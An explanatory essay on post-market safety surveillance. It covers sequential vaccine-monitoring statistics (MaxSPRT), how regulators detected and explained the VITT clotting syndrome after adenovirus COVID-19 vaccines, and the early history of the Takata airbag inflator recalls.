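The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between the CDC and several American healthcare organisations, searches medical records for harms automatically. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) reports that it began near real-time monitoring in 2004, with fresh data every week. By 2015 it was monitoring all new childhood vaccines and some adult ones this way. The FDA's Sentinel System does similar work for drugs and other medical products. Insurers and health systems keep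 their own data, run the FDA's queries on it, and send back the results.

Frequent checks find harms sooner, but they also cause false alarms. A single test at the usual 5% level wrongly condemns a harmless vaccine one time in 20. Someone who repeats the test every week for a year gives chance 52 opportunities. If each week's result were independent of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

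1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

The real figure is lower, because each week's total includes all the earlier weeks, but it is still several times 5%. Similarly, a gambler will usually be ahead at some point in the evening, and can make a profit if he is free to stop then.

The maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) solves this by setting one higher bar in advance and using it at every check. Let c be the number of cases so far and μ the number expected by coincidence. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by a factor RR, the probability of exactly c cases is given by the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

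e^(−RR × μ) × (RR × μ)^c / c!

The test compares this probability with the probability when RR is 1, meaning that the vaccine is harmless. Nobody knows the true value of RR, so the test uses the value that fits the data best, which is c / μ. Dividing the two probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c / μ)

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is set to 0 if there are no more cases than expected. An alert is raised as soon as the LLR reaches the critical value. If it never does, monitoring stops once the number of expected cases reaches a limit T.

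Kulldorff and Silva calculated the critical values so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is 5%, no matter how often anyone checks the data. Longer monitoring creates more opportunities for a false alarm, so it requires a higher critical value. The value is 3.30 if T is 5, 3.63 if T is 20, and 3.95 if T is 100.

In its original form, MaxSPRT could raise an alert after one case. With T at 20, this would happen if the case appeared before about 0.01 cases were expected by chance. Kulldorff and Silva recommend waiting for at least four cases. Ruling out very early alerts also lowers the threshold for later ones, to 3.18 in this example. When they tested a minimum of three cases for a vaccine that doubles the risk, the chance of detecting the harm rose from 92.1% to 93.6%, and the average alert came slightly sooner.

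Here is an invented example in which an alert requires at least four cases. About 0.2 cases a week are expected by coincidence among people given a vaccine, and monitoring is planned for 100 weeks, so T is 20. By week 10 there are 6 cases where 2 were expected. A one-off test would raise the alarm, since 6 or more cases would occur by chance only 1.7% of the time. But the LLR is 2.59, which is below 3.18, so monitoring continues. By week 15 there are 9 cases where 3 were expected. The LLR is now 3.89, which is above 3.18, so the alert goes out.

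These counts are delayed because the cases among people vaccinated in a given week are not complete until everyone's risk window has passed. With a 42-day window, the results are at least six weeks old.

How long detection takes depends heavily on the size of the increase. The next table uses Kulldorff and Silva's averages for monitoring with T at 100 and a minimum of three cases. The last column applies them to an invented illness with a background rate of 1 in 100,000 a year and a 42-day window. Coincidence would produce one case of this illness per 870,000 people vaccinated.

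| The vaccine multiplies the risk by | Average expected cases at the time of the alert | People vaccinated by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 300,000 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.3 million |
| 3 | 2.82 | 2.5 million |
| 2 | 8.87 | 7.7 million |
| 1.5 | 28.52 | 25 million |

Stopping early makes small increases in risk hard to detect. If monitoring ends at 20 expected cases instead of 100, the chance of detecting a 50% increase falls from 98% to 49%. Kulldorff and Silva therefore advise planning for a long monitoring period, since extending an automated search of records is cheap, unlike extending a clinical trial. But while an alert is delayed, millions of people outside the system keep using the product.

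MaxSPRT treats the number of expected cases as certain, so an error in the background rate carries over into the result. Schuemie and colleagues showed the effect using their list of conditions that the flu vaccine does not cause. With monthly checks and no correction, the comparison with the previous season raised false alarms for 28.0% of them. MaxSPRT reduced this only to 18.3%.

They then used the harmless conditions to estimate how far off the method usually was, and raised the threshold for a signal to allow for that error. Together with MaxSPRT, this calibration reduced the false alarm rate to 5.4%, close to the intended 5%. Their simulations suggest the calibration also makes real harms easier to miss when the data are biased.

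A better comparison reduced false alarms more than any correction did. Schuemie and colleagues also compared each vaccinated person with the same person at other times of the same season, leaving out the 30 days before vaccination because people tend to get vaccinated when they are well. This design cancels out everything about a person that stays the same, such as sex or a chronic illness. Before any correction, it raised false alarms for 4.3% of the harmless conditions. But the test covered only one vaccine in one database, and the design suits sudden illnesses better than slow ones such as cancer.

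Unlike spontaneous reporting, weekly monitoring requires analysts to choose the illness and the risk window in advance, so they cannot monitor a harm that nobody has thought of. It also requires a health system large enough for a very rare harm to appear in its records.

### Strange illnesses and ordinary ones

Some illnesses, such as the skin disease toxic epidermal necrolysis, are so rarely caused by anything other than a medicine that one report is enough to justify a closer look. EMA recommends that regulators keep a list of these designated medical events and that reviewers see every report of them, regardless of the statistics.

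A handful of cases can be persuasive when the expected number is very small. In an invented example, a strange illness normally affects one person in ten million a year, and five cases appear within 28 days among five million people vaccinated. Coincidence would produce about 0.04 cases, so the ratio of observed to expected cases is about 130. If the background rate were really ten times higher, the ratio would still be 13. No plausible mistake in the rate or the window could account for the cases. Doctors are also more likely to report something they have never seen before, as they did with the clotting syndrome after COVID-19 vaccines.

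Now suppose a drug raises the risk of heart attack by 5%, and five million people take it for a year. If 300 in every 100,000 would have had a heart attack anyway, the drug adds 750 cases to the expected 15,000. A family doctor with 2,000 patients on the drug would see, on average, 6.3 heart attacks a year instead of 6. Few doctors would report any of them, because heart attacks are common. Even if they reported them all, the PRR would rise only slightly above 1, well below the usual threshold of 2. The painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attack by much more than 5%, yet it stayed on the market for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004.

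Medical records are of limited help because the estimated background rate may be wrong. Chance typically shifts a count of 15,000 heart attacks by only about 120 in either direction. But if the estimate is 5% too low, a harmless drug will appear to cause 750 heart attacks, and if it is 5% too high, a drug that does cause 750 will appear harmless. A larger database does not fix this, because it repeats the same error with more patients. A randomised trial would avoid the error by letting chance decide who takes the drug, but it would have to follow more than four million people for a year to detect a 5% increase reliably.

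## The clotting syndrome after COVID-19 vaccines

In early 2021, health services gave tens of millions of people COVID-19 vaccines based on an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson had altered the virus so that it could not reproduce, and used it to carry a coronavirus gene into the recipient's cells. Roughly one recipient in 200,000 developed a dangerous illness, according to *Researchers pinpoint cause of rare but life-threatening blood clots*, a news report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. These people had blood clots, often in the brain or abdomen, and too few platelets, the cells that normally form clots.

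Doctors named the illness vaccine-induced immune thrombocytopenia and thrombosis (VITT). Regulators usually count cases under a broader term, thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS), which covers clots with low platelets whether or not anyone has shown that a vaccine caused them.

### One case in the trials

AstraZeneca's trials had given the vaccine to just over 12,000 people, according to the European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 vaccine safety update VAXZEVRIA* (2021), so they had only about a 6% chance of including a case of the illness.

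Johnson & Johnson's trial had 43,783 participants, about half of them on a placebo, and included a case of the syndrome. FDA's *Janssen Ad26.COV2.S (COVID-19) Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document* describes a healthy man of 25 who had a fever and headache nine days after his injection. On day 19 he had a seizure, and a scan showed bleeding in his brain. Two days later doctors found a clot in one of the large veins that drain the brain. They removed it, but by day 23 a new one had formed.

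The trial doctor at first thought the vaccine had caused the clot, and the company paused the trial. Experts found no clear cause, but suggested that a recent infection and an unusual feature of the man's anatomy might have contributed. The doctor and the company later judged the clot unrelated to the vaccine, and the trial resumed.

Published estimates put the background rate of brain-vein clots at 2 to 16 per million people a year. Among some 21,900 vaccinated people followed for four weeks, the chance of at least one such clot was therefore between 0.3% and 3%. A clot in such a group looks suspicious, but there are so many rare illnesses that a trial of this size will usually include a few of them by chance.

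The FDA was less sure than the company. Clots of all kinds had occurred 15 times in the vaccine group and 10 times in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The agency could not rule out the vaccine as a cause and recommended monitoring for clots once the vaccine was in wide use.

The FDA's summary of the young man's illness does not mention his platelet count. After the vaccine was on the market, *Summary of Reports of Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia Syndrome (TTS) in U.S*, a set of slides by Nair, an FDA official, listed the illness as a clot in a brain vein with low platelets. In February 2021 nobody knew that this combination mattered.

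### Clusters in hospitals

Doctors noticed the clotting syndrome within weeks of January 29, 2021, when the EU approved the AstraZeneca vaccine. *Vaccine Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia* describes five patients whom one team saw in two weeks, all with clots in the veins of the brain, bleeding in the brain and low platelets. They had received the vaccine one to two weeks earlier, and four died despite intensive treatment. In Graz, Austria, doctors treated two young women who had developed severe, persistent headaches one to two weeks after their first dose.

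These patients stood out because brain-vein clots are rare, and having them together with low platelets is much rarer. *Immune Responses against SARS-CoV-2*, which includes the Graz cases, notes that brain-vein clots make up less than 1% of strokes. Four out of five people with brain-vein clots have an ordinary risk factor, such as pregnancy or the contraceptive pill. Before 2021, doctors had seen the combination mainly in people with blood cancers or autoimmune disease.

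The blood thinner heparin was already known to cause this combination of clots and low platelets. Heparin binds to platelet factor 4 (PF4), a protein that platelets release, and in some patients the immune system makes antibodies against the pair. The antibodies activate platelets, which clump into clots. This uses up platelets, so their count falls.

*Coagulopathies after Vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 May Be Derived from a Combined Effect* summarises a series of 11 patients from Germany and Austria, in whom researchers found what looked like the same reaction even though they had not taken heparin. Nine patients had clots in the veins of the brain, three in the veins of the abdomen, and three in the lungs, and some had more than one kind. Including further patients whose blood the researchers tested, 28 had antibodies against PF4, and the blood of all 28 activated platelets when the researchers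 added PF4.

Meanwhile, regulators were checking for a bad batch. On March 10, EMA's safety committee gave its preliminary view that there was no specific problem with a batch used in Austria. Eight days later it reported finding no link to any batch or factory. By then 17 countries had suspended the vaccine, at least temporarily, according to Health Policy Watch.

The European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), published on March 18, reports that about 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. Among those under 50, the agency's committee expected 1.35 clots in the brain's veins by coincidence within 14 days of vaccination, but doctors had reported 12. If the vaccine did not cause these clots, the chance of 12 or more cases would be about 1 in 45 million.

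The committee also announced that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clots, because the 469 clots reported were fewer than it expected. That inference was weak, because under-reporting alone could have kept the count low. Researchers in Denmark and Norway later compared vaccinated people with the general population and found more clots in the veins among the vaccinated, although the added risk to each person was small.

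### How many clots would have occurred anyway

By early April, the EU's database held reports of 169 brain-vein clots and 53 abdominal-vein clots among 34 million recipients. Rzymski, Perek and Flisiak (2021), in *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination*, calculated a combined rate of 6.5 per million. They noted that this might still be within the background rate of 2 to 16 brain-vein clots and 1 to 7 abdominal-vein clots per million a year, but warned that the reported and background rates were not directly comparable.

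The comparison misleads because the background rate covers a whole year, while most of the reported clots occurred within 14 days of vaccination. If a town normally has 26 burglaries a year and then has 26 in a fortnight, the police should not be reassured that the annual figure is normal. Over 14 days, coincidence would produce this many brain-vein clots at the lowest background rate:

34,000,000 × (14 / 365) × (2 / 1,000,000) = 2.6

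At the highest rate, 20.9 clots would be expected. The 169 reported clots are therefore 8 to 65 times the expected number. The 53 reported abdominal-vein clots are 6 to 41 times the expected number.

On April 13, Schuchat and Marks (2021) announced in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* that American regulators were reviewing six cases of brain-vein clots with low platelets among more than 6.8 million doses given. That is 0.9 cases per million doses, which is below the lowest annual background rate. But scaling that rate from 14 days to a year gives 23 per million, which is above the highest.

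The next table shows both calculations for the lowest and highest rates in the published range, and for the rate of 11.6 per million given in *A Puzzling Diagnosis of Cerebral Vein Thrombosis in a COVID-19-Vaccinated Patient*.

| Brain-vein clots per million people a year | Expected in Europe (169 reported) | Ratio | Expected in the US (6 reported) | Ratio | Chance of 6 or more in the US by coincidence |
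|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 65 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.002% |
| 11.6 | 15.1 | 11 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 9% |
| 16 | 20.9 | 8 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 24% |

The European ratios are somewhat too high, because some of the 169 clots began after day 14. But even if half of them did, the ratio at the highest background rate would still be 4. There were also probably more cases than the database showed, because of under-reporting.

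Publicity affected the European count too. On March 22, the database held 62 brain-vein clots for 25 million people, or 2.5 per million. Within about two weeks the rate doubled to 5 per million. Some of the increase came from delay, because people vaccinated in mid-March had not had time to fall ill by March 22 and doctors take time to file reports. Much of the rest was probably extra reporting prompted by the suspensions. Even so, the March 22 count was already four times what the highest background rate would produce.

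### Why six American cases were enough

The six American cases were convincing because all six patients had low platelets as well as brain-vein clots. The clots alone would have been weak evidence, because if the true background rate were 16 per million, six or more cases would follow a harmless vaccine about a quarter of the time.

In a later South African study, *Vascular thrombosis after single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine in healthcare workers*, Jacobson, Schapkaitz and colleagues (2023) used British medical records to estimate that about 0.09 cases of the combination would be expected among 477,234 people. That implies a background rate of at most about 2 per million a year, which is probably too high, since it equals the lowest published rate for brain-vein clots of every kind. Even at that rate, coincidence would have produced only about 0.5 cases among the 6.8 million American recipients,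 and the chance of six or more would have been less than 1 in 50,000.

This calculation is meaningful because the Americans did not pick the combination after seeing their patients. EMA had described it on March 18, and Nair dates the six American cases from March 19 to April 12. Those cases were therefore a test, in different people, of a pattern that Europeans had already found with a similar vaccine.

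The patients and the timing also matched. All six were women aged 18 to 48, and their symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

### What counts as a case

At first no diagnostic code existed for the illness, so regulators needed a case definition. In the United States, FDA doctors read incoming VAERS reports every day for possible cases, and staff requested medical records to confirm both the clot and the low platelet count. They searched first for clots in large or unusual vessels, and only later for heart attacks, ordinary strokes and leg clots, because those are common even without vaccination.

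The Brighton Collaboration, an international group that writes case definitions for vaccine safety, now defines both TTS and VITT. *A systematic review of vaccine-induced immune thrombosis and thrombocytopenia* (Ker, Ghataure and colleagues, 2026) sets out the criteria.

| Criterion | Definite TTS | Definite VITT |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 150 billion platelets per litre of blood, or a fall of at least half | Required | Required |
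| A new clot | Required | Required |
| Onset 4 to 30 days after vaccination (42 for a clot only in the leg or lung) | Required | Required |
| High D-dimer, a fragment left when clots break down | Not required | Required |
| Antibodies against PF4 | Not required | Required |
| No more plausible explanation | Required | Not required |

A patient can also have definite VITT without meeting all five criteria in the right-hand column. If the patient's antibodies activate platelets in a laboratory test, three of the other four criteria are enough.

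The choice of definition makes a large difference. Ker and colleagues collected published cases of 42 patients who had received vaccines that contain no adenovirus. Only five had definite VITT. The 42 included 18 German patients who had received an mRNA vaccine. All 18 met the definition of definite TTS, but none had the PF4 antibody or definite VITT. A regulator who counted TTS would therefore conclude that mRNA vaccines sometimes cause the illness, but would see very little sign of this by counting VITT instead.

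The common PF4 test measures whether antibodies in the patient's blood stick to PF4, usually combined with heparin or a similar molecule. A functional test mixes the patient's blood serum with platelets and PF4 to see whether the platelets activate. The functional test matters because about 5% of the population have PF4 antibodies that do no harm, according to *Understanding thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination* (Buoninfante, Andeweg and colleagues, 2022).

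Some versions of the common test also miss cases. *COVID-19 Pathogenesis* describes a 48-year-old American woman with clots in her brain and abdomen after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Her first test was negative, but a second test, which paired PF4 with a different molecule, gave a reading more than six times the upper limit of normal.

Of the first 15 confirmed patients in the United States, 11 had results from a PF4 test, and all 11 were positive. If 5% of people would test positive anyway, the probability of getting 11 positives by chance would be about 1 in 200 trillion.

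### Who was at risk

Nair's slides break down those 15 patients by age and sex. By April 21, health services had given 7.98 million doses, split almost equally between women and men.

| Group | Cases | Doses | Cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–29 | 3 | 579,709 | 5.2 |
| Women 30–39 | 7 | 594,215 | 11.8 |
| Women 40–49 | 3 | 692,370 | 4.3 |
| Women 50–64 | 2 | 1,367,529 | 1.5 |
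| Women 65 and over | 0 | 757,710 | 0 |
| Men 18–49 | 0 | 1,977,330 | 0 |
| Men 50 and over | 0 | 2,010,144 | 0 |

If men and women had faced the same risk, the chance that all 15 patients would be women was about 1 in 33,000. But men could still have been at some risk. By the rule of three, even with no cases among them, the rate in men under 50 could have been as high as 1.5 per million, and doctors were still reviewing possible male cases. In a later series of American patients, 69% were women.

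Buoninfante and colleagues report that the early excess of women among patients in Europe seemed partly to reflect who was being vaccinated. Several countries offered the vaccine first to groups that included many younger women, such as health workers. In Britain, women made up only 55% of 220 patients with definite or probable VITT after 24 million first doses. The patients' median age was 48, and 22% died. A regulator who looks only at the list of patients can mistake a difference in who was vaccinated for a difference in risk, so doses also have to be counted by age and sex.

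Overall estimates range from 3.2 to 16.1 cases per million doses for the AstraZeneca vaccine and from 1.7 to 3.7 for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Several things probably contribute to the fivefold range for AstraZeneca. Countries defined the syndrome differently, vaccinated different age groups, and varied in how often their hospitals measured platelets or ran a PF4 test. Hospitals in poorer countries often lacked the tests, so patients there may never have been counted. Buoninfante and colleagues add that ethnic or genetic differences may matter.

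The South African study followed 477,234 health workers, three-quarters of them women, after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but even a group that large could settle little. Two had definite or possible VITT. One of the two had a brain-vein clot with low platelets. That one case was 10.6 times the expected number, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 58.8, so the data were compatible with the vaccine making such clots less common or nearly 60 times as common. The patient's platelets were only just below the threshold, and her PF4 test was negative.

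### What the large studies found

After reports showed that the illness existed, researchers turned to medical records, partly to measure the risk without relying on what doctors chose to report.

In *Comparative risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome or thromboembolic events*, Li, Burn and colleagues (2022) used records from five European countries and the United States. They compared people who had received different vaccines, because people who choose vaccination differ from those who do not. They matched 1.3 million recipients of a first AstraZeneca dose with 2.1 million recipients of Pfizer's mRNA vaccine who were similar in age, health and other recorded characteristics. They counted illnesses over the next 28 days and corrected for remaining bias using 92 conditions that the vaccines could not plausibly cause.

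Low platelet counts were 1.33 times as common after the AstraZeneca vaccine (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.50). That is about 9 extra cases per 100,000 people over the 28 days, nearly 20 times the usual estimate for VITT. Most of the extra cases were therefore falls in platelets without the clots. AstraZeneca's trials had also recorded falls in platelet counts, mostly mild and without symptoms.

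Vein clots with low platelets were 2.26 times as common after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine as after Pfizer's, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.93 to 5.52, so the study could not exclude chance. At 1.7 to 3.7 cases per million, only one to three of the study's roughly 760,000 Johnson & Johnson recipients would have had the syndrome. The records also lacked PF4 results, so the count included ordinary clots in people who happened to have low platelets, which made any real difference look smaller.

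Researchers in the Nordic countries studied the AstraZeneca vaccine by comparing observed cases with the number expected, vaccinated with unvaccinated people over the same period, and each patient's risk after vaccination with the same patient's risk at other times. The three methods gave estimates of 16 to 25 brain-vein clots per million vaccinations. Because each method has different weaknesses, this rough agreement makes it less likely that a flaw in any one method produced the result. The researchers saw no such pattern after the mRNA vaccines.

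British studies also found an increase in brain-vein clots. *Update on Thromboembolic Events After Vaccination Against COVID-19* (Anastasiou, Sanidas and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis that found them 1.93 times as common in the 28 days after the AstraZeneca vaccine (1.20 to 3.11). A study of English hospital records found the increase only in people under 65.

Among 46 million people in England, those who had received either the AstraZeneca or the Pfizer vaccine had fewer clots in arteries and veins overall than unvaccinated people. COVID-19 itself causes clots, so the vaccines probably prevented some. People also tend to get vaccinated when they feel well, which would lower the rate of clots among vaccinated people even if the vaccines did nothing. Either way, a study that counted only total clots would have missed VITT and made the AstraZeneca vaccine look harmless.

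### Pauses, age limits and withdrawals

Regulators agreed on the evidence before they agreed on how to respond. On March 18, EMA's committee judged that the AstraZeneca vaccine's benefits outweighed the risk and asked for a warning on the label. At its April 6–9 meeting, it concluded that the vaccine plausibly caused the clots and listed them as a very rare side effect, meaning one that affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 people. It did not recommend an age limit, but several countries restricted the vaccine to older people.

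The European Commission then asked EMA to look into their concerns. Medical Xpress' *AstraZeneca vaccine benefits increase with age* (2021) reported on April 23 that the agency had found the benefits outweighed the risks in adults of all ages, and grew with age and the infection rate. The European Medicines Agency's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) weighed the benefits against the risks at the infection levels of September 2020, March 2021 and January 2021.

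Figures from the Johnson & Johnson trial show why the balance of benefit and risk depends so much on age and infection rates. From day 14 onwards, 29 people on the placebo and 2 on the vaccine were hospitalised with COVID-19, out of about 19,500 in each group. The vaccine therefore prevented about 1,400 hospital admissions per million people over roughly two months. Even among women in their thirties, the worst-affected group, it caused about 12 clotting cases per million.

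But the trial took place when infections were high, and older people were much more likely to end up in hospital. Suppose a healthy woman of 35 in a country with few infections had a hundredth of the average trial participant's risk. Vaccinating a million women like her would prevent 14 hospital admissions and cause 12 cases of VITT. Three of the first 15 American patients with VITT had died by April 21, so the vaccine would probably do her more harm than good.

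This calculation compares the vaccine with no vaccine. Countries with enough mRNA doses could offer younger people those instead, so accepting the clot risk gave them no benefit except perhaps an earlier appointment. Li and colleagues argue that the comparison that matters is between vaccines. The case for the adenovirus vaccines was stronger in poorer countries, because they were easier to store and Johnson & Johnson's needed only one dose. South Africa suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on April 13 and resumed its use on April 28, with closer screening of people at risk of clots, more information for recipients, and monitoring by text message.

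The American pause lasted from April 13 to April 23. One stated reason was to make sure that doctors knew how to recognise and treat the illness, because clots are usually treated with heparin, which doctors feared would make VITT worse. There is some evidence that the warning to doctors worked, since five of the first 15 confirmed patients entered hospital after it went out, when their doctors knew what to look for. It is not known whether the warning saved any of them. Six of the 15 patients had received heparin, but none of the three who died had.

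The pauses' effect on public confidence is harder to measure. Rzymski and colleagues warned that news of severe illness after vaccination could quickly cause fear and hesitancy, and lead to inconsistent political decisions. In the United States, use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from about 1.1 million doses a week in the six weeks before the pause to about 400,000 a week between its end and July 8. But vaccination slowed overall that spring, because the people most eager to be vaccinated had already had their doses. The warning about clots would also have deterred some people even without a pause. The drop is therefore an upper limit on how much the pause reduced use of that vaccine, and it does not show how many people switched to another vaccine and how many went without.

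In the end, many European countries limited or dropped the AstraZeneca vaccine, and the United States abandoned Johnson & Johnson's.

### The cause, five years later

Regulators had acted without knowing how the vaccines caused the clots. Early theories attributed them to free DNA in the vaccine, the vaccine virus's outer shell, or a stabilising chemical in the AstraZeneca product. Johnson & Johnson suspected the coronavirus spike protein, combined with inflammation and something unusual about the patient. Evidence against the spike protein was already strong by 2022. VITT antibodies did not bind to it, and when 11 people who had recovered from VITT caught COVID-19, their PF4 antibody levels did not rise significantly.

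According to Flinders University in Australia, its researchers linked the PF4 antibodies to a particular inherited antibody gene in 2022, after finding the same gene in all five patients they studied. In 2023, researchers in Canada described a nearly identical illness in people who had caught an ordinary adenovirus and had not recently been vaccinated. A year later, the groups showed that the antibodies from the two kinds of patient were indistinguishable, which pointed to the adenovirus itself as the trigger.

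*Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT* (2026), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February, identified the part of the virus responsible. The researchers determined the amino acid sequences of PF4 antibodies from 21 patients and sequenced the relevant antibody genes of 100. The patients had one of two versions of the gene IGLV3-21, \*02 or \*03. Their antibodies also shared a mutation, K31E, which replaces lysine with glutamic acid at position 31.

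People inherit the gene variant but not the mutation. When the immune system responds to an infection, antibody genes mutate at random in the cells that make antibodies, and the cells whose antibodies bind best multiply. In VITT, one of these mutations produces an antibody that binds to the wrong target.

To find the original target, the researchers sorted the patients' antibodies by which adenovirus proteins they attached to. Those that attached to protein VII, which lies in the core of the virus, included antibodies matching the ones that attack PF4. Those that attached to the intact virus or its other proteins did not.

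The most direct evidence came from reversing the mutation in a clot-causing antibody. With lysine restored at position 31, the antibody no longer promoted clotting in the laboratory or in mice, and it bound protein VII more strongly than PF4. Evidently the antibody began as a normal response to the adenovirus, and the mutation redirected it to the patient's own PF4.

This mechanism explains much of what regulators had seen. The illness is rare because it requires both the inherited variant and an unlucky mutation. Many people have had adenovirus colds, so their immune cells may already recognise protein VII, which would explain why symptoms can appear as early as five days after a first dose. The mRNA vaccines contain no adenovirus, so the mechanism would not apply to them. It does not explain why the risk was higher in younger people, who are no more likely than older people to have inherited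 the variant.

The researchers propose altering or removing protein VII in future adenovirus vaccines, including those for diseases such as Ebola. Laboratory tests could show that a redesigned vaccine no longer provokes the harmful antibody. To confirm in people that it is safer than the old vaccines, a company would need a trial of about 600,000 people with no cases of the syndrome.

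## The Takata airbag recalls

Patients with the clotting syndrome fell ill within days of vaccination, and several reached the same specialists. The harm from airbags made by the Japanese company Takata appeared much more slowly, in cars scattered across many countries. The first known failure was in 2003 and the first recall in 2008, but Takata did not agree to a national recall in the United States until 2015.

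The defect has killed at least 28 people in the United States and injured more than 400, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). Carmakers have recalled about 67 million Takata inflators in the country, and NHTSA calls this the largest and most complex vehicle recall in American history.

### How the inflator fails

An inflator is a metal canister in the steering wheel or dashboard that holds a solid propellant. In a crash, an electrical signal ignites the propellant, which produces gas that fills the airbag. In a defective Takata inflator, the propellant burns too fast. The pressure bursts the canister and drives hot pieces of metal through the bag at the person behind it. Survivors have lost eyes and teeth or suffered deep cuts to the face and neck. Among drivers whose inflator ruptured, one in ten died, according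 to NHTSA's *Coordinated Remedy Order* (2015).

In 2000 Takata began selling inflators that used ammonium nitrate as the propellant. The company's *Report of TK Holdings Inc. Pursuant to Paragraph 33.a* (2016), a history of the defect that its lawyers wrote to meet an NHTSA requirement, explains the choice. About 92% of the new propellant turned into gas, compared with 40% for the older sodium azide, so the inflators could be smaller and lighter. The new propellant was also less toxic.

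Pure ammonium nitrate crystals change shape and volume at about 32°C, a temperature that a parked car may cross every summer day. Repeated swelling and shrinking would crack the pressed wafers of propellant. Takata mixed in potassium nitrate to prevent the change, and this seems to have worked. The Fraunhofer Institute for Chemical Technology, a German laboratory that Takata hired, later found that the crystals had stayed stable.

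The inflators' main weakness was moisture. Those in the fatal cases contained no drying agent, and moisture from humid air seeped in over the years. Fraunhofer's tests suggested that daily temperature swings speed this up. The swings also drive water out of the booster, a small charge that ignites the main propellant, and into the main propellant, which becomes more porous. Propellant burns at its surface, and a porous wafer has far more surface than a solid one, so it releases its gas too quickly.

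This process requires moisture, temperature swings and time, so ruptures were most common in old cars in places like Florida and Puerto Rico. The earliest deaths and injuries involved newer inflators, including one that ruptured in 2004 in a 2002 Honda. Many of those first inflators had a second defect, badly pressed propellant, which made them fail sooner. These cases contradict NHTSA's observation, reported by Fortune (2016), that all the deaths and injuries had involved inflators at least seven years old.

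Takata's tests before sale could not have revealed the slow damage. They were too short, like a vaccine trial that ends too early to catch late effects, and too unlike real use. The propellant passed even though the company baked it at 107°C for up to 816 hours (34 days), twice as long as carmakers usually asked, and cycled it between −40°C and 105°C up to 305 times. In 2015 and 2016, Takata and Fraunhofer found that the carmakers' standard tests do not reproduce the moisture that gets into an inflator on the road.

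### The first ruptures

Takata had evidence of problems with its airbag inflators before drivers did. During validation tests in 2000, some inflators failed to meet a carmaker's specifications, and a few burst. Takata's final reports to its customers omitted these failures or altered the results.

In 2003 an inflator ruptured in a BMW in Switzerland. Takata concluded that workers had packed in too much propellant and treated the case as a one-off. In May 2004 another ruptured in a Honda Accord in Alabama. Honda filed an early warning report with NHTSA, one of 245 reports of deaths and injuries that year, according to *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff. A single injury claim gave the agency little reason to suspect the airbag's design. Takata never recovered the inflator and had only a few photographs of it, and it tentatively decided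 that this case was an anomaly too.

Honda said that Takata had assured it in 2004 that the rupture was an anomaly, but Takata says it learned of the rupture in 2005. Two former Takata employees told the *New York Times* that after the rupture the company secretly tested 50 inflators from scrapyards, that two cracked, and that executives ordered the data deleted. Takata told the Senate committee that it had tested no scrapyard inflators in 2004. If the employees are right, two failures in 50 would mean that probably between 0.5% and 14% of such inflators would crack.

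Either way, Takata was better placed than anyone else to connect the Swiss and American cases, because it had supplied both carmakers.

In June 2007 Honda told Takata of two more ruptures, and in August of a third, all in 2001 Honda Civics. Takata (2009), a letter answering NHTSA's questions, gives the dates of what followed. By September Takata had a theory involving moisture, which it presented to Honda. In October it reported that inflators from salvage yards showed no problems. Between March and July 2008 it collected about 85 more inflators from the suspect production lots, and presented the results that October.

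Honda decided on November 4, 2008 that the cars were defective and told NHTSA a week later, according to NHTSA's *RQ 09-004 Opening Resume* (2009). This was about 17 months after Honda first called Takata about the 2007 cases. The recall covered 3,940 cars.

### Five explanations in five years

The 2007 ruptures involved inflators that Takata had made within about two weeks of each other, in the autumn of 2000. This seemed like strong evidence of a mistake in the factory, and Takata spent the next six years looking for one. Each time it found a possible mistake, Honda or another carmaker recalled the cars that the mistake could have affected. Then new evidence pointed to defective inflators in cars outside the recall.

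| Recall | Explanation at the time | Cars recalled in the US | What the explanation missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Propellant got damp during assembly | 3,940 | Weak propellant and ruptures in inflators from other dates |
| June 2009 | One press, the Stokes, squeezed the propellant too lightly until February 2001 | About 440,000 | Weak propellant from later dates |
| February 2010 | The same press, over its whole working life | 378,758 more | A rupture outside the recalled range, reported in 2011 |
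| December 2011 | Poor records had mixed up propellant from different presses | 272,779 more | A rupture, studied in 2012, with propellant from a newer press |
| April 2013 | On the passenger side, a press ran with its quality check switched off, and workers left propellant out over weekends | Several carmakers' | Ruptures in Florida and Puerto Rico in 2013 and 2014 |

The factory faults were probably real. They made some inflators fail years before the rest, so the first failures clustered among inflators made in particular weeks and on particular machines. Takata's investigators concluded that only inflators with these faults were at risk, but heat and moisture were slowly damaging the others too.

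In May 2013, a month after the passenger-side recall, the consulting firm BakerRisk calculated that significant moisture could enter two types of passenger inflator over long periods of heat and humidity. Takata did not conclude that humidity was the likely cause until a year later.

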